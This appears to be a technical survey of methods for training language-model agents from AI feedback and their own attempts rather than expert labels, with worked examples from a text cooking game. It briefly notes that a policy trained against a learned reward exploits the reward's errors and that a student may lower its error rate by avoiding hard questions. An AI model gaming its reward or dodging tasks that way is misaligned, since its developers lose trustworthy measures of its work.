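# Training language-model agents from AI feedback without expert labels

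## What does it mean to train an agent without expert labels?

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out what it writes, such as a search, a click or a command, and returns the result so that the model can choose its next action. To make an agent better at its tasks, developers need a signal of which actions were good. An expert, either a person or a stronger model, can provide this signal by demonstrating the task or marking the right action at each step. These expert labels are expensive to collect, and nobody can supply them for a task that no available expert does well. Much recent work therefore tries to replace them with two other signals: the success or failure of the agent's own attempts, and AI feedback, which means scores, comparisons, critiques or probabilities that a model produces.

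### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. At each step, the agent takes an action and reads the text that comes back, called the observation. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole tool call as one action, however many tokens it takes. This unit makes sense for agents, so a step here means one action, not one token. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the task, the actions and the observations.

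The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines these probabilities given the whole history of the attempt, because an agent seldom sees the complete state of its world. For example, it can't see whether the tomato is inside a closed fridge.

A reward is a number that scores an action or a finished attempt. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write it as a function with three cases: a task reward on completion, a reward for progress at a particular step, and zero otherwise. They contrast this with the earlier preference training of language models, where the model gave one response to a prompt and received one score, which could only apply to that response. When an agent takes twenty actions, a single score at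 the end doesn't show which of them caused it. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

Most of the reinforcement-learning methods maximise some version of this quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the total reward for actions $a_t$ in states $s_t$, averaged over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces. (Many versions also discount later rewards slightly.) The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is the weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. To compute the divergence, we divide each action's probability under the trained policy by its probability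 under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over actions drawn from the trained policy. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and grows as the trained policy more often takes actions that were rare under the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy checks its inventory 80% of the time and takes the knife 20% of the time, and training swaps these probabilities, the divergence at that step is about 0.83. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.08 points.

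Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, added the penalty because their reward came from a learned model, and a policy optimized hard enough against a learned reward will exploit its errors. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) adds that training without any constraint often produces incoherent text, but that keeping the policy close to a fixed model can prevent it from reaching the best behaviour.

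*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal policy under a KL-penalized objective is the reference policy with each output $x$ reweighted by its reward, $\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. The reference policy acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. An output that the reference policy never produces therefore stays at probability zero, however large its reward. Reward amplifies what the starting model already does occasionally, which is one reason so many methods begin with a round of imitation.

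*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up for single responses, in which the model receives a reward once, at the end, and a KL penalty at every token. The penalty measures only the distance from the old model and would be the same whether or not the task succeeded, so it is not dense feedback on the task, though it can look like it.

### A cooking attempt and four test environments

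*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the credit problem with a cooking game, and a simplified version is enough to show how most of the methods differ. The agent is in a kitchen with a tomato in its inventory and makes five moves: examine cookbook, check inventory, take knife, chop tomato, prepare meal. The game gives one point for chopping the tomato and one for preparing the meal. The attempt therefore scores two out of two, and the rewards for the five moves are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.

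All three moves earned zero, but they were not equally useful. The agent learned from the cookbook that the recipe called for chopped tomato, and it could not have chopped anything without the knife. Checking the inventory probably changed nothing.

The game behind the example is First TextWorld Problems, in which an agent must find a recipe in a simulated house, gather the ingredients and cook. Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition* describes the real scoring, which also gives points for picking up a needed ingredient and for eating the meal. *TextWorld* (2018) introduced the engine that generates such games, and TextWorld's *The Cooking Game* lists options for adding ingredients, closing the doors or enlarging the house to up to twelve rooms. The 2019 competition had 4,440 games for training, 222 for validation and 514 for the final test. The winning agent, which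 built its commands from templates, took 91.9% of the available points, and Microsoft Research conceded that the games require little long-term planning. They are therefore a modest test of ability, but still a decent place to compare training signals, since a poor result is unlikely to come from the difficulty of planning far ahead.

Three other environments recur. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world with 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of text games that mirror a visual simulator, with six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it in its place.

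### Six properties of a training method

In the cooking game, expert labels would be a walkthrough with the five right commands or an expert's rating of each move. A walkthrough from a stronger model also counts as an expert label, because the learner still depends on something that can already do the task. All four environments have demonstrations of some kind: walkthroughs for the cooking games, more than 1,600 human demonstrations for WebShop, 30 hand-coded "oracle" programs for ScienceWorld, and expert policies for ALFWorld.

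A method is "label-free" if no expert labels the agent's trajectories, but it can still rely on ground truth and on human work done beforehand. When the agent clicks "buy" in WebShop, a program computes a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the product meets, scaled down if it is the wrong type of product. To build WebShop, Yao, Chen and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 12,087 requests and pruned the list of product attributes by hand. ScienceWorld goes further by including expert knowledge in its scoring code. Each task has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals that, as Wang and colleagues put it, "nudge agents in the direction of canonical solutions".

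AI feedback is automated feedback that comes from a model's judgement. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts automated signals by source: a model that critiques its own outputs, a separately trained model, fixed rules, stores of knowledge, and tools such as compilers. The point counter in the cooking game is a fixed rule, so its scores are not AI feedback. If the judge is a much stronger model than the agent, its judgements may raise the question of whether they are themselves expert labels.

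Step-level supervision does not always involve a dense reward. An agent that learns to copy the cooking walkthrough has a target at each of the five steps but receives no reward. Its training doesn't show how bad a different move would have been, and if the walkthrough contains an idle inventory check, the agent learns to make idle inventory checks. A dense reward is a number that is informative at most steps. The game's own rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 are sparse, but a judge that marked the moves +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 would make the reward dense. A flat penalty of 0.01 per move would not, because it would be the same whichever move the agent chose.

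An agent that only sees perfect walkthroughs gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Shridhar and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with two copies of one agent. One learned from a fixed set of expert demonstrations, while the other acted in the text games during training and the same expert supplied the right actions. In the visual simulator, the first copy succeeded on 6% of tasks in familiar rooms and 5% in new ones, and the second copy succeeded on 19% and 10%. Both copies needed the expert, so an agent can learn from its own attempts and still depend on expert labels.

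Calibration is the most ambiguous of the six. A reward is calibrated when its scores match the real rate of success, so about eighty of every hundred attempts that a judge scores at 0.8 should succeed. The word also applies to an agent's stated confidence, such as a 90% chance that the meal will match the recipe, though an agent can be perfectly calibrated about its own failures and still keep failing. Some work on agents also uses "calibration" to mean repairing a trajectory before training by replacing a bad action with a better one, and the repaired trajectory need not contain any probabilities.

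### How AI feedback replaced human ratings

AI feedback developed alongside chatbots, where an attempt is a single response. The starting point is 2022 work by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and to rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against that model. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The contractors' judgments were still noisy, as they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

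Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model to do part of the rating in *Constitutional AI*. Their assistant first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and they fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers using about ten written principles, and a preference model trained on those comparisons supplied the reward. They called this "RL from AI Feedback". Humans still judged which answers were more helpful, and the initial assistant had already learned from human feedback.

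In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI labels more broadly than Bai and colleagues had. They trained reward models on the same data, once with the original human preferences and once with preferences from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, and asked people to judge the resulting policies. For summaries, the judges preferred the AI-feedback policy to a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy to that baseline 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. In the dialogues that tested harmlessness, 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses were harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

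The labeller in the main experiment was much larger than the model being trained, which makes it something close to an expert. To address this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary task with a labeller of the same size as the model, and judges still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time. In the helpfulness task, they had the same checkpoint they were about to train score the responses from 1 to 10, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 66% of the time. These smaller experiments seem to me more important for training without experts than the main one.

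*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that plain fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's answers consistently matched or beat reinforcement learning from AI feedback, so some of its reported gains may reflect weak demonstrations in the initial training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a policy can inherit and amplify its evaluator's biases. A judge that can pick the better of two summaries may still be unable to tell which of an agent's actions was more useful, such as taking a knife or checking the inventory.

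### A checklist of claims

Yao and colleagues compare nine methods for training agents in a table with five columns. Their own method, MISE, in which the agent scores its own steps after an attempt, is the only one with a tick in all five. The yes and no entries below come from their table, with brief descriptions added.

| Method | How it trains the agent | AI feedback | Label-free | Dense reward | Reinforce | Calibrate |
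|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supervised fine-tuning: copies given trajectories | no | no | no | no | no |
| PPO | Policy-gradient algorithm with a learned value estimate | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| RFT | Rejection sampling: copies the agent's own successes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| DPO | Makes the preferred item of a pair more probable | no | no | no | yes | no |
| ETO | DPO with an expert trajectory as the preferred item | no | no | no | yes | no |
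| StepAgent | Compares the agent's action with the expert's at each step | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GRM | Generative reward model: a language model gives a verdict in text | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| PRM | Process reward model: a model scores each step | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| MISE | The agent scores its own steps in hindsight | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Papers that propose a method often include a table like this, with columns that tend to favor that method. This table is best read as about forty-five separate claims, several of which look doubtful even before one reads the papers described in the other eight rows.

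The table's "label-free" column lists DPO and process reward models (PRMs) as needing labels, yet Yao and colleagues use an online form of DPO and a self-evaluating PRM as label-free baselines in their experiments. Whether DPO needs an expert depends on where its preference pairs come from, and whether a PRM does depends on who or what scored its training steps. Reward density also depends on more than the algorithm. PPO uses whatever reward the environment gives it, so it gets a single number per attempt in WebShop but fairly regular rewards in ScienceWorld, which has subgoals.

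The meaning of the "Reinforce" column is less clear, but it seems to track the type of training objective rather than whether a method learns from the agent's own attempts. RFT fails it although it learns only from the agent's own attempts, and DPO passes although its preference pairs can come from any source. There is also no column for step-level supervision, so SFT gets five crosses even though it has a target for every action.

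The two ticks under "calibrate" may not mean the same thing either. StepAgent uses an expert's actions, while MISE rewards the agent when the share of steps it judged good is close to the share of points it earned. An agent could earn that reward even if it judged the inventory check good and the knife step bad.

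## What can an agent learn by imitating an expert or a stronger model?

The simplest way to train an agent is to show it how a person or another model did the task and make that behaviour more probable. This is called behavioural cloning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the learner is a language model. It requires demonstrations but no reward.

### Which tokens the agent copies

A demonstration is a text in which the expert's actions alternate with the environment's replies. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, join the task, the actions and the observations into one sequence of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_l$ and minimise

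$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{l} m_k\,\log\pi_\theta(t_k\mid t_{<k})\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for a token in one of the expert's actions and 0 for any other token. In the cooking game, it works like this:

| Text in the walkthrough | Source | Counts toward the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Cook the meal in the cookbook | task | no |
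| examine cookbook | expert | yes |
| The recipe calls for a chopped tomato | game | no |
| take knife | expert | yes |
| You take the knife | game | no |

If the model gives "take knife" a probability of 0.2 at that point, the command adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22. The model still reads the masked text, because it needs the recipe to know why to take the knife. It isn't trained to write the game's replies, because the game will always supply them. Song and colleagues' demonstrations also include short reasoning before each action, which the agent learns to copy too.

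### What imitation has achieved

Song and colleagues used SFT as the first stage of ETO, which then learns from preference pairs. Their base model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. After SFT on 1,938 WebShop demonstrations, its average reward rose from 17.9 to 63.1 out of 100, about level with GPT-4, which had no special training and scored 63.2. In ALFWorld, it went from completing no tasks to completing 67.2% of those in unfamiliar rooms, while GPT-4 completed 38.1%. In ScienceWorld, the trained model did less well on new variations, scoring 53.0 compared with 67.4 on familiar kinds of task.

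Much smaller models have since passed some of these scores. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (Gan, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 808 demonstrations, and it reached 76.9% in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms. The paper also cites LM-BUTLER, a 2021 agent with only 345 million parameters, which reached 95% after training on 3,553 expert demonstrations, though the two tests followed different protocols.

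The results were similar in the cooking game. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all 4,440 walkthroughs, which took about nine hours on one GPU. The model's completion rate on the test games rose from 17.2% to 58.5%, compared with 51.1% for GPT-4o.

However, imitation doesn't always help. Du, Luo and colleagues (*PACT*, 2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on tool-use traces written mainly by the larger Qwen3-235B. Average scores on three benchmarks fell from 17.6 to 16.4 for the smaller model and from 25.9 to 22.7 for the larger of the two. Du and colleagues argue that copying one fixed solution can constrain a model too much when several solutions would work. Another possible reason is that these models could already use tools, so they had less to gain from demonstrations than Llama 2 did.

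### Errors compound away from the expert's path

If an agent has a 5% chance of departing from the expert's path at each step, it has only a 36% chance of staying on that path for twenty steps. Once it departs, it may stray further because it has not practiced recovering. For example, an agent that walks into the wrong room sees a history unlike anything in its training, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

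Agreement with an expert on the expert's own histories can be a poor guide to how well an agent will do alone. In one of Gan's comparisons, two students learned the same actions but with different extra labels. Given a ready-made history, they chose the expert's next action 48.4% and 49.1% of the time. When they had to continue from their own earlier actions, the first completed 55.2% of the tasks and the second 31.0%.

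One remedy is to add mistakes to the training data, each followed by a recovery. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built a customer-support agent that sometimes repeated the same search after it returned nothing. This happened in roughly 5–7% of cases, even when the software returned a warning that the agent had already made that call. They inserted repeated calls into some demonstrations, followed by the warning and a sensible response. They masked the repeated calls from the loss so that the agent could learn the recovery without learning the mistake.

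*STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for mistakes. It lets an imitation-trained agent explore, and estimates the value of each action by having the agent try to finish the task five times from that point. It marks a deviation at the first action after which the agent's success rate is lower than it was after the expert's previous action. GPT-4o then replaces that action with the expert's and writes a thought explaining the correction, and the expert's remaining steps complete the trajectory.

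Across four test sets in ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulator, the resulting agent averaged 70.9, against 62.5 for plain SFT. (The paper reports an SFT average of 63.3, which doesn't match its four scores.) The advantage was larger when the test began with a wrong action in the history. In ALFWorld, the agent then scored 86% against SFT's 62% on familiar tasks, and 80% against 69% on new ones.

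Most of the gain seems to come from the data, since ordinary SFT on the repaired trajectories already reached 69.6. When the agent, rather than GPT-4o, wrote the reflections, the average was 68.0, but the correct action and everything after it still came from the expert.

### The agent copies the expert's flaws

Following the walkthroughs wins the cooking game, but they include a command to open every door on the route, even if it is already open. In the test games, Yao and colleagues found that the untrained Llama 3 tried to open an already open door 15 times, while the model trained on walkthroughs did so 909 times.

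Some of this difference may arise because a better agent gets through more doors, but the habit is clearly in the data, and the SFT loss does not discourage it. Further training with MISE, the paper's self-scoring method, reduced the count to 665, removing only about a quarter of the attempts even though its feedback targets wasted steps.

A human expert can also be right for reasons that the agent can't see. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in replies by human support staff against the documents and customer records available to their agent. They could fully verify only 74.8%. Many of the rest could well have been true, because the staff had access to more records, but an agent that copies such replies learns to assert things it can't know.

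An agent trained on replies that a model had rewritten to keep only the supported claims addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, possibly because the rewriting left the answers accurate but incomplete. Training on complete trajectories from GPT-5.5 raised this to 80.4%.

### When does a stronger model count as an expert?

GPT-5.5 had an advantage over the human staff as a demonstrator because it worked with the same tools and records as the student. A model can therefore provide better demonstrations than a person who is better at the job. But its trajectories are still expert labels, because the student still depends on a better system, even without a human demonstrator.

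A student can sometimes outperform its teacher. Stoianov and colleagues discarded trajectories in which a judge found unsupported claims or broken rules. The student then made such errors in 13.6% of its text answers, compared with 15.8% for its teacher, GPT-5.5. However, it gave text answers in 60.2% of cases, compared with the teacher's 70.9%, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding harder questions. In Gan's experiments, which kept only successful demonstrations, the student stayed well below its teacher, DeepSeek-v4-pro, which completed 88.1% of the same ALFWorld tasks.

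### On-policy distillation: the student acts and the teacher scores

With SFT, the student learns in situations that the teacher reached. On-policy distillation has the teacher give feedback in situations that the student reached, which is a more direct answer to compounding errors. Each round has four steps:

1. The student attempts the task and chooses all the actions itself.
2. A frozen teacher reads the same history and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student wrote.
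3. Each token receives a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

In *Muted Distillation* (2026), the score for a token $y$, given all the text $h$ before it, amounts to

$$A(y)=\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid h)}{\pi_S(y\mid h)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. Treat each cooking command as one token for simplicity. If the student checks its inventory with probability 0.5 and the teacher would do so with probability 0.1, the score is −1.61. If the student takes the knife with probability 0.2 and the teacher's probability is 0.6, the score is +1.10. Averaged over what the student writes, the score is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. Raising it therefore pulls the student toward the teacher, much as the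 KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning holds a policy near its reference.

This direction of the divergence, known as reverse KL, is "mode-seeking", meaning the student can settle on one good approach without learning all of the teacher's alternatives. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to take the knife or the tomato first. A student that always takes the knife has a divergence of 0.69, while one that always makes a move to which the teacher gives a 1% chance has a divergence of 4.6.

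On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token without written demonstrations, but the teacher must be available throughout training and the trainer must be able to read its probabilities. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to extend the approach to "black-box" teachers, which return text but not their probabilities.

### Why agents make distillation harder

The method was already popular for mathematics and code, where a model writes one long answer. *TurnOPD* (2026) points out that when the student is an agent, its early actions change its later observations, and so change the contexts in which the teacher must give scores.

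*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect through the teacher's perplexity, which is high when the teacher assigns low probability to the student's text. Perplexity rose from step to step within an attempt, and long training did little to reduce it. Small errors had led the student into situations that were unfamiliar to the teacher too, so the teacher's guidance was probably least reliable where the student most needed it.

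Their solution is to let the teacher take some of the steps. The teacher takes all of them at first, and its share falls to zero over the first 80% of training. Averaged over three students in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, this produced success rates 25.5% higher in relative terms than plain on-policy distillation. The smallest student gained the most. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) instead replays the beginning of a successful trajectory and lets the student finish, then gradually gives the student more of the task.

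Several results suggest that the size of the disagreement between teacher and student is a poor guide to where the teacher's feedback should be concentrated. *ATOD* (2026) reports smaller gaps between the two at later steps, where both models read a history that may be full of the student's errors. A small gap there can mean that neither model can identify a good action. In *Progress-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Multimodal Agents* (2026), the size of the disagreement predicted later failure slightly worse than chance over almost 29,000 steps.

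Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, tested a 32-billion-parameter teacher's advice to a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In situations from ScienceWorld and WebShop, they let the student continue both from its own action and from the teacher's. Where the two disagreed most, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of decisions and success into failure in 10.8%. Another comparison found that in 20.6% of these decisions, the teacher could usually finish the task after its own action but the student rarely could.

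A stronger model can be an expert at the task without being a good teacher for a particular student, because it may recommend the first move of a plan that the student can't carry out. Zhang and colleagues therefore give extra weight to the teacher's feedback only at steps where the student failed after its own action but succeeded after the teacher's. In WebShop, the student's success rate was 45.7% with this method, compared with 28.0% with plain on-policy distillation and 38.7% with the best competing method. The method is no longer pure imitation, because it relies on outcomes in the environment as well as the teacher's feedback.

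### Getting more from each demonstration

Gan's main experiment tested what a student should copy when demonstrations are scarce. One student learned only the teacher's actions, while another also learned to name the current stage of the task (finding the object, processing it or delivering it). With 200 demonstrations, the stage labels raised the success rate in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms from 48.0% to 67.7%. With 404 or 808 demonstrations, the labels did not change the average success rate.

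The stage labels seem to help the student move on to the next part of a task. In 52 heating tasks where both students had found the right object, the student trained with labels heated it in 49, and the student trained without them did so in 28. Shuffling the labels among the training steps removed the benefit. The labels reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but they come from hand-written rules about household tasks.

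Copying the teacher's reasoning along with its actions was much less effective than copying the actions alone. A student trained on 404 demonstrations with the teacher's full reasoning succeeded in only 5.0% of tasks, often because the software couldn't parse its output. Making it choose from a list of legal actions raised this to 48.3%, still far below the 72.4% achieved by the student that copied only actions. This may be partly because the action makes up a small fraction of the tokens in the loss when the explanation is long.

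Du and colleagues keep the expert's traces but hide them from the agent while it attempts each task. After the agent receives a reward, the update compares the probability of each token under the new and old policies, with the expert's trace added to the context of both. A separate SFT loss covers the expert's reasoning and tool calls, and its influence shrinks as training goes on. For 40% of the prompts, the update leaves out the trace so that the agent doesn't come to rely on a trace it won't have later.

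With this method, the two Qwen3 models averaged 23.1 and 35.8, compared with 21.0 and 32.7 for the best alternative. The results depended on how the traces entered the update. On one benchmark, adding the SFT loss to ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the larger model's score from 31.6 to 30.2, but adding it to the version with hidden traces raised the score from 31.9 to 33.2.

Demonstrations can also become part of the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human work from the policy's. If an output passes an automatic check, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. If it fails, the reward is zero. On bug fixing, training raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 65% while its edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. Reinforcement learning on the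 tests alone tended to produce complete rewrites. The experiments used single responses, so we don't yet know whether the method works for an agent's whole trajectory.

### Is imitation a good start for reinforcement learning?

Agents are usually trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. Stoianov and colleagues tested whether SFT was worthwhile for their support agent. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, to train both the off-the-shelf Qwen3.6-27B and the same model after SFT on GPT-5.5's trajectories, with the same reward for each.

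| Training | Answers with unsupported claims or broken rules | Addressed the customer's need | Gave a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| GRPO only | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Without SFT, the model made slightly fewer errors and gave many more answers, but was somewhat worse at meeting the customer's need. Stoianov and colleagues suspect that SFT had passed on the teacher's preferences about when to answer, and that GRPO only partly undid them. Du and colleagues also found that adding an SFT stage before one of their reinforcement-learning baselines slightly lowered the average for both Qwen3 models.

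The cooking game gives the opposite result. With Yao and colleagues' best reinforcement learning method without walkthroughs, Llama 3 8B scored 28.9% on the test games, but it scored 62.7% when the same method started from the SFT model. The comparison is uneven because the SFT model had also seen 4,440 extra games, but the model's starting ability probably still explains much of the disagreement. Llama 2 completed no ALFWorld tasks before SFT, so a reward for success would have given it almost nothing to learn from. A recent model that already succeeds sometimes can learn from those successes, and imitating a teacher first may only give it the teacher's habits.

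## What can an agent learn from the success or failure of its own attempts?

In many environments, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, for example by confirming that a heated mug is on the right shelf or by running tests on the agent's code. The result doesn't show what the agent should have done differently. But nobody has to demonstrate the task, and the agent can make as many attempts as its developers can afford.

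### Rejection sampling: copying the attempts that worked

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) turns an agent's own successes into demonstrations. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for agents:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ.
2. The environment scores each attempt.
3. The trainer throws away the attempts that failed.
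4. Supervised fine-tuning makes the actions in the remaining attempts more probable.

The improved agent can then repeat the cycle with new attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls rejection sampling one of the "most widely used yet least documented" methods in its field. Easy tasks produce most of the successes, so hard tasks can be underrepresented in the training data. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, therefore allocates more attempts to tasks that the agent seldom completes.

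RFT needs no expert if the agent makes the attempts itself. In *T²PO* (2026), a Qwen3 model trains for one pass on its own high-scoring attempts before reinforcement learning begins, mainly so that it stops producing malformed actions. Developers can also apply the filter to a stronger model's attempts, but this version relies on expert labels. *Marathoner* (2026) uses the stronger Kimi K3 to attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, then trains on the 40,820 successes.

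RFT's main weakness is that the agent learns nothing from its failures. Suppose the cooking agent reads the cookbook, takes the knife, chops the tomato and then runs out of moves in the wrong room. RFT discards the whole attempt, including the three good moves. In a manual analysis of 20 trajectories, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* classified at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts as mistakes. RFT also doesn't use the evidence that walking into the wrong room was a bad move, so it lowers the probability of such moves only indirectly, by making other moves more probable.

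### The policy gradient: using failures too

Policy-gradient methods estimate how a small change in the model's parameters $\theta$ would change its average reward, then adjust the parameters to raise it. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent produces trajectory $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ is the final reward. A change in $\theta$ affects how often each trajectory occurs but not its reward, so the gradient is $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\nabla P_\theta(\tau)$. Because $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, we can rewrite this sum as an average over trajectories that the agent actually produces.

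The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. This leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

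where $h_t$ is the history before action $a_t$. The trainer can therefore run some attempts and make every action in them more probable in proportion to the final reward, without knowing how the kitchen works.

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, actions in successful attempts get a weight of 1 and actions in failed attempts get 0. This is the same as the first update in RFT. To learn from failures as well, the trainer subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in four succeeds, the success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so the update makes the actions in failed attempts less probable.

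Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because an agent's action probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting the same amount from the weight of every possible action has no net effect. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, meaning how much better an attempt went than expected.

### PPO: small updates and a learned baseline

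Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm, adds a limit on how much each update can change the policy. Attempts are expensive, so trainers often use the same batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO tracks the difference with the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)$ and maximises

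$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy took the knife with probability 0.20. If taking the knife had a positive advantage, raising its probability to 0.24 increases the objective, but raising it further brings no more benefit. If checking the inventory had a probability of 0.50 and a negative advantage, the benefit of lowering it stops at 0.40.

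PPO also trains a second model, the critic, to predict the future reward from each point in an attempt. With a reward of 1 for success, the critic's value $V(h_t)$ is an estimate of the chance of success. The change in this estimate after an action, plus any reward, is $\delta_t=r_t+V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$. Without discounting, PPO usually computes the advantage as

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

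The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda=1$, those predictions cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(h_t)$. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the immediate change $\delta_t$.

### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples $n$ attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

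$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

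GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO can treat an agent's whole trajectory as one response, as long as it masks the environment's text from the loss. Every action in the attempt then gets the same advantage.

The table applies this to the successful cooking attempt, assuming the game only reports success at the end and the other three attempts failed. For PPO, it uses a hypothetical critic that estimates the chance of success at 25% at the start, 40% after the agent reads the cookbook, still 40% after it checks its inventory, 60% after it takes the knife and 85% after it chops the tomato.

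| Move | RFT | GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| examine cookbook | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +0.15 |
| check inventory | 1 | +1.73 | +0.60 | 0 |
| take knife | 1 | +1.73 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| chop tomato | 1 | +1.73 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
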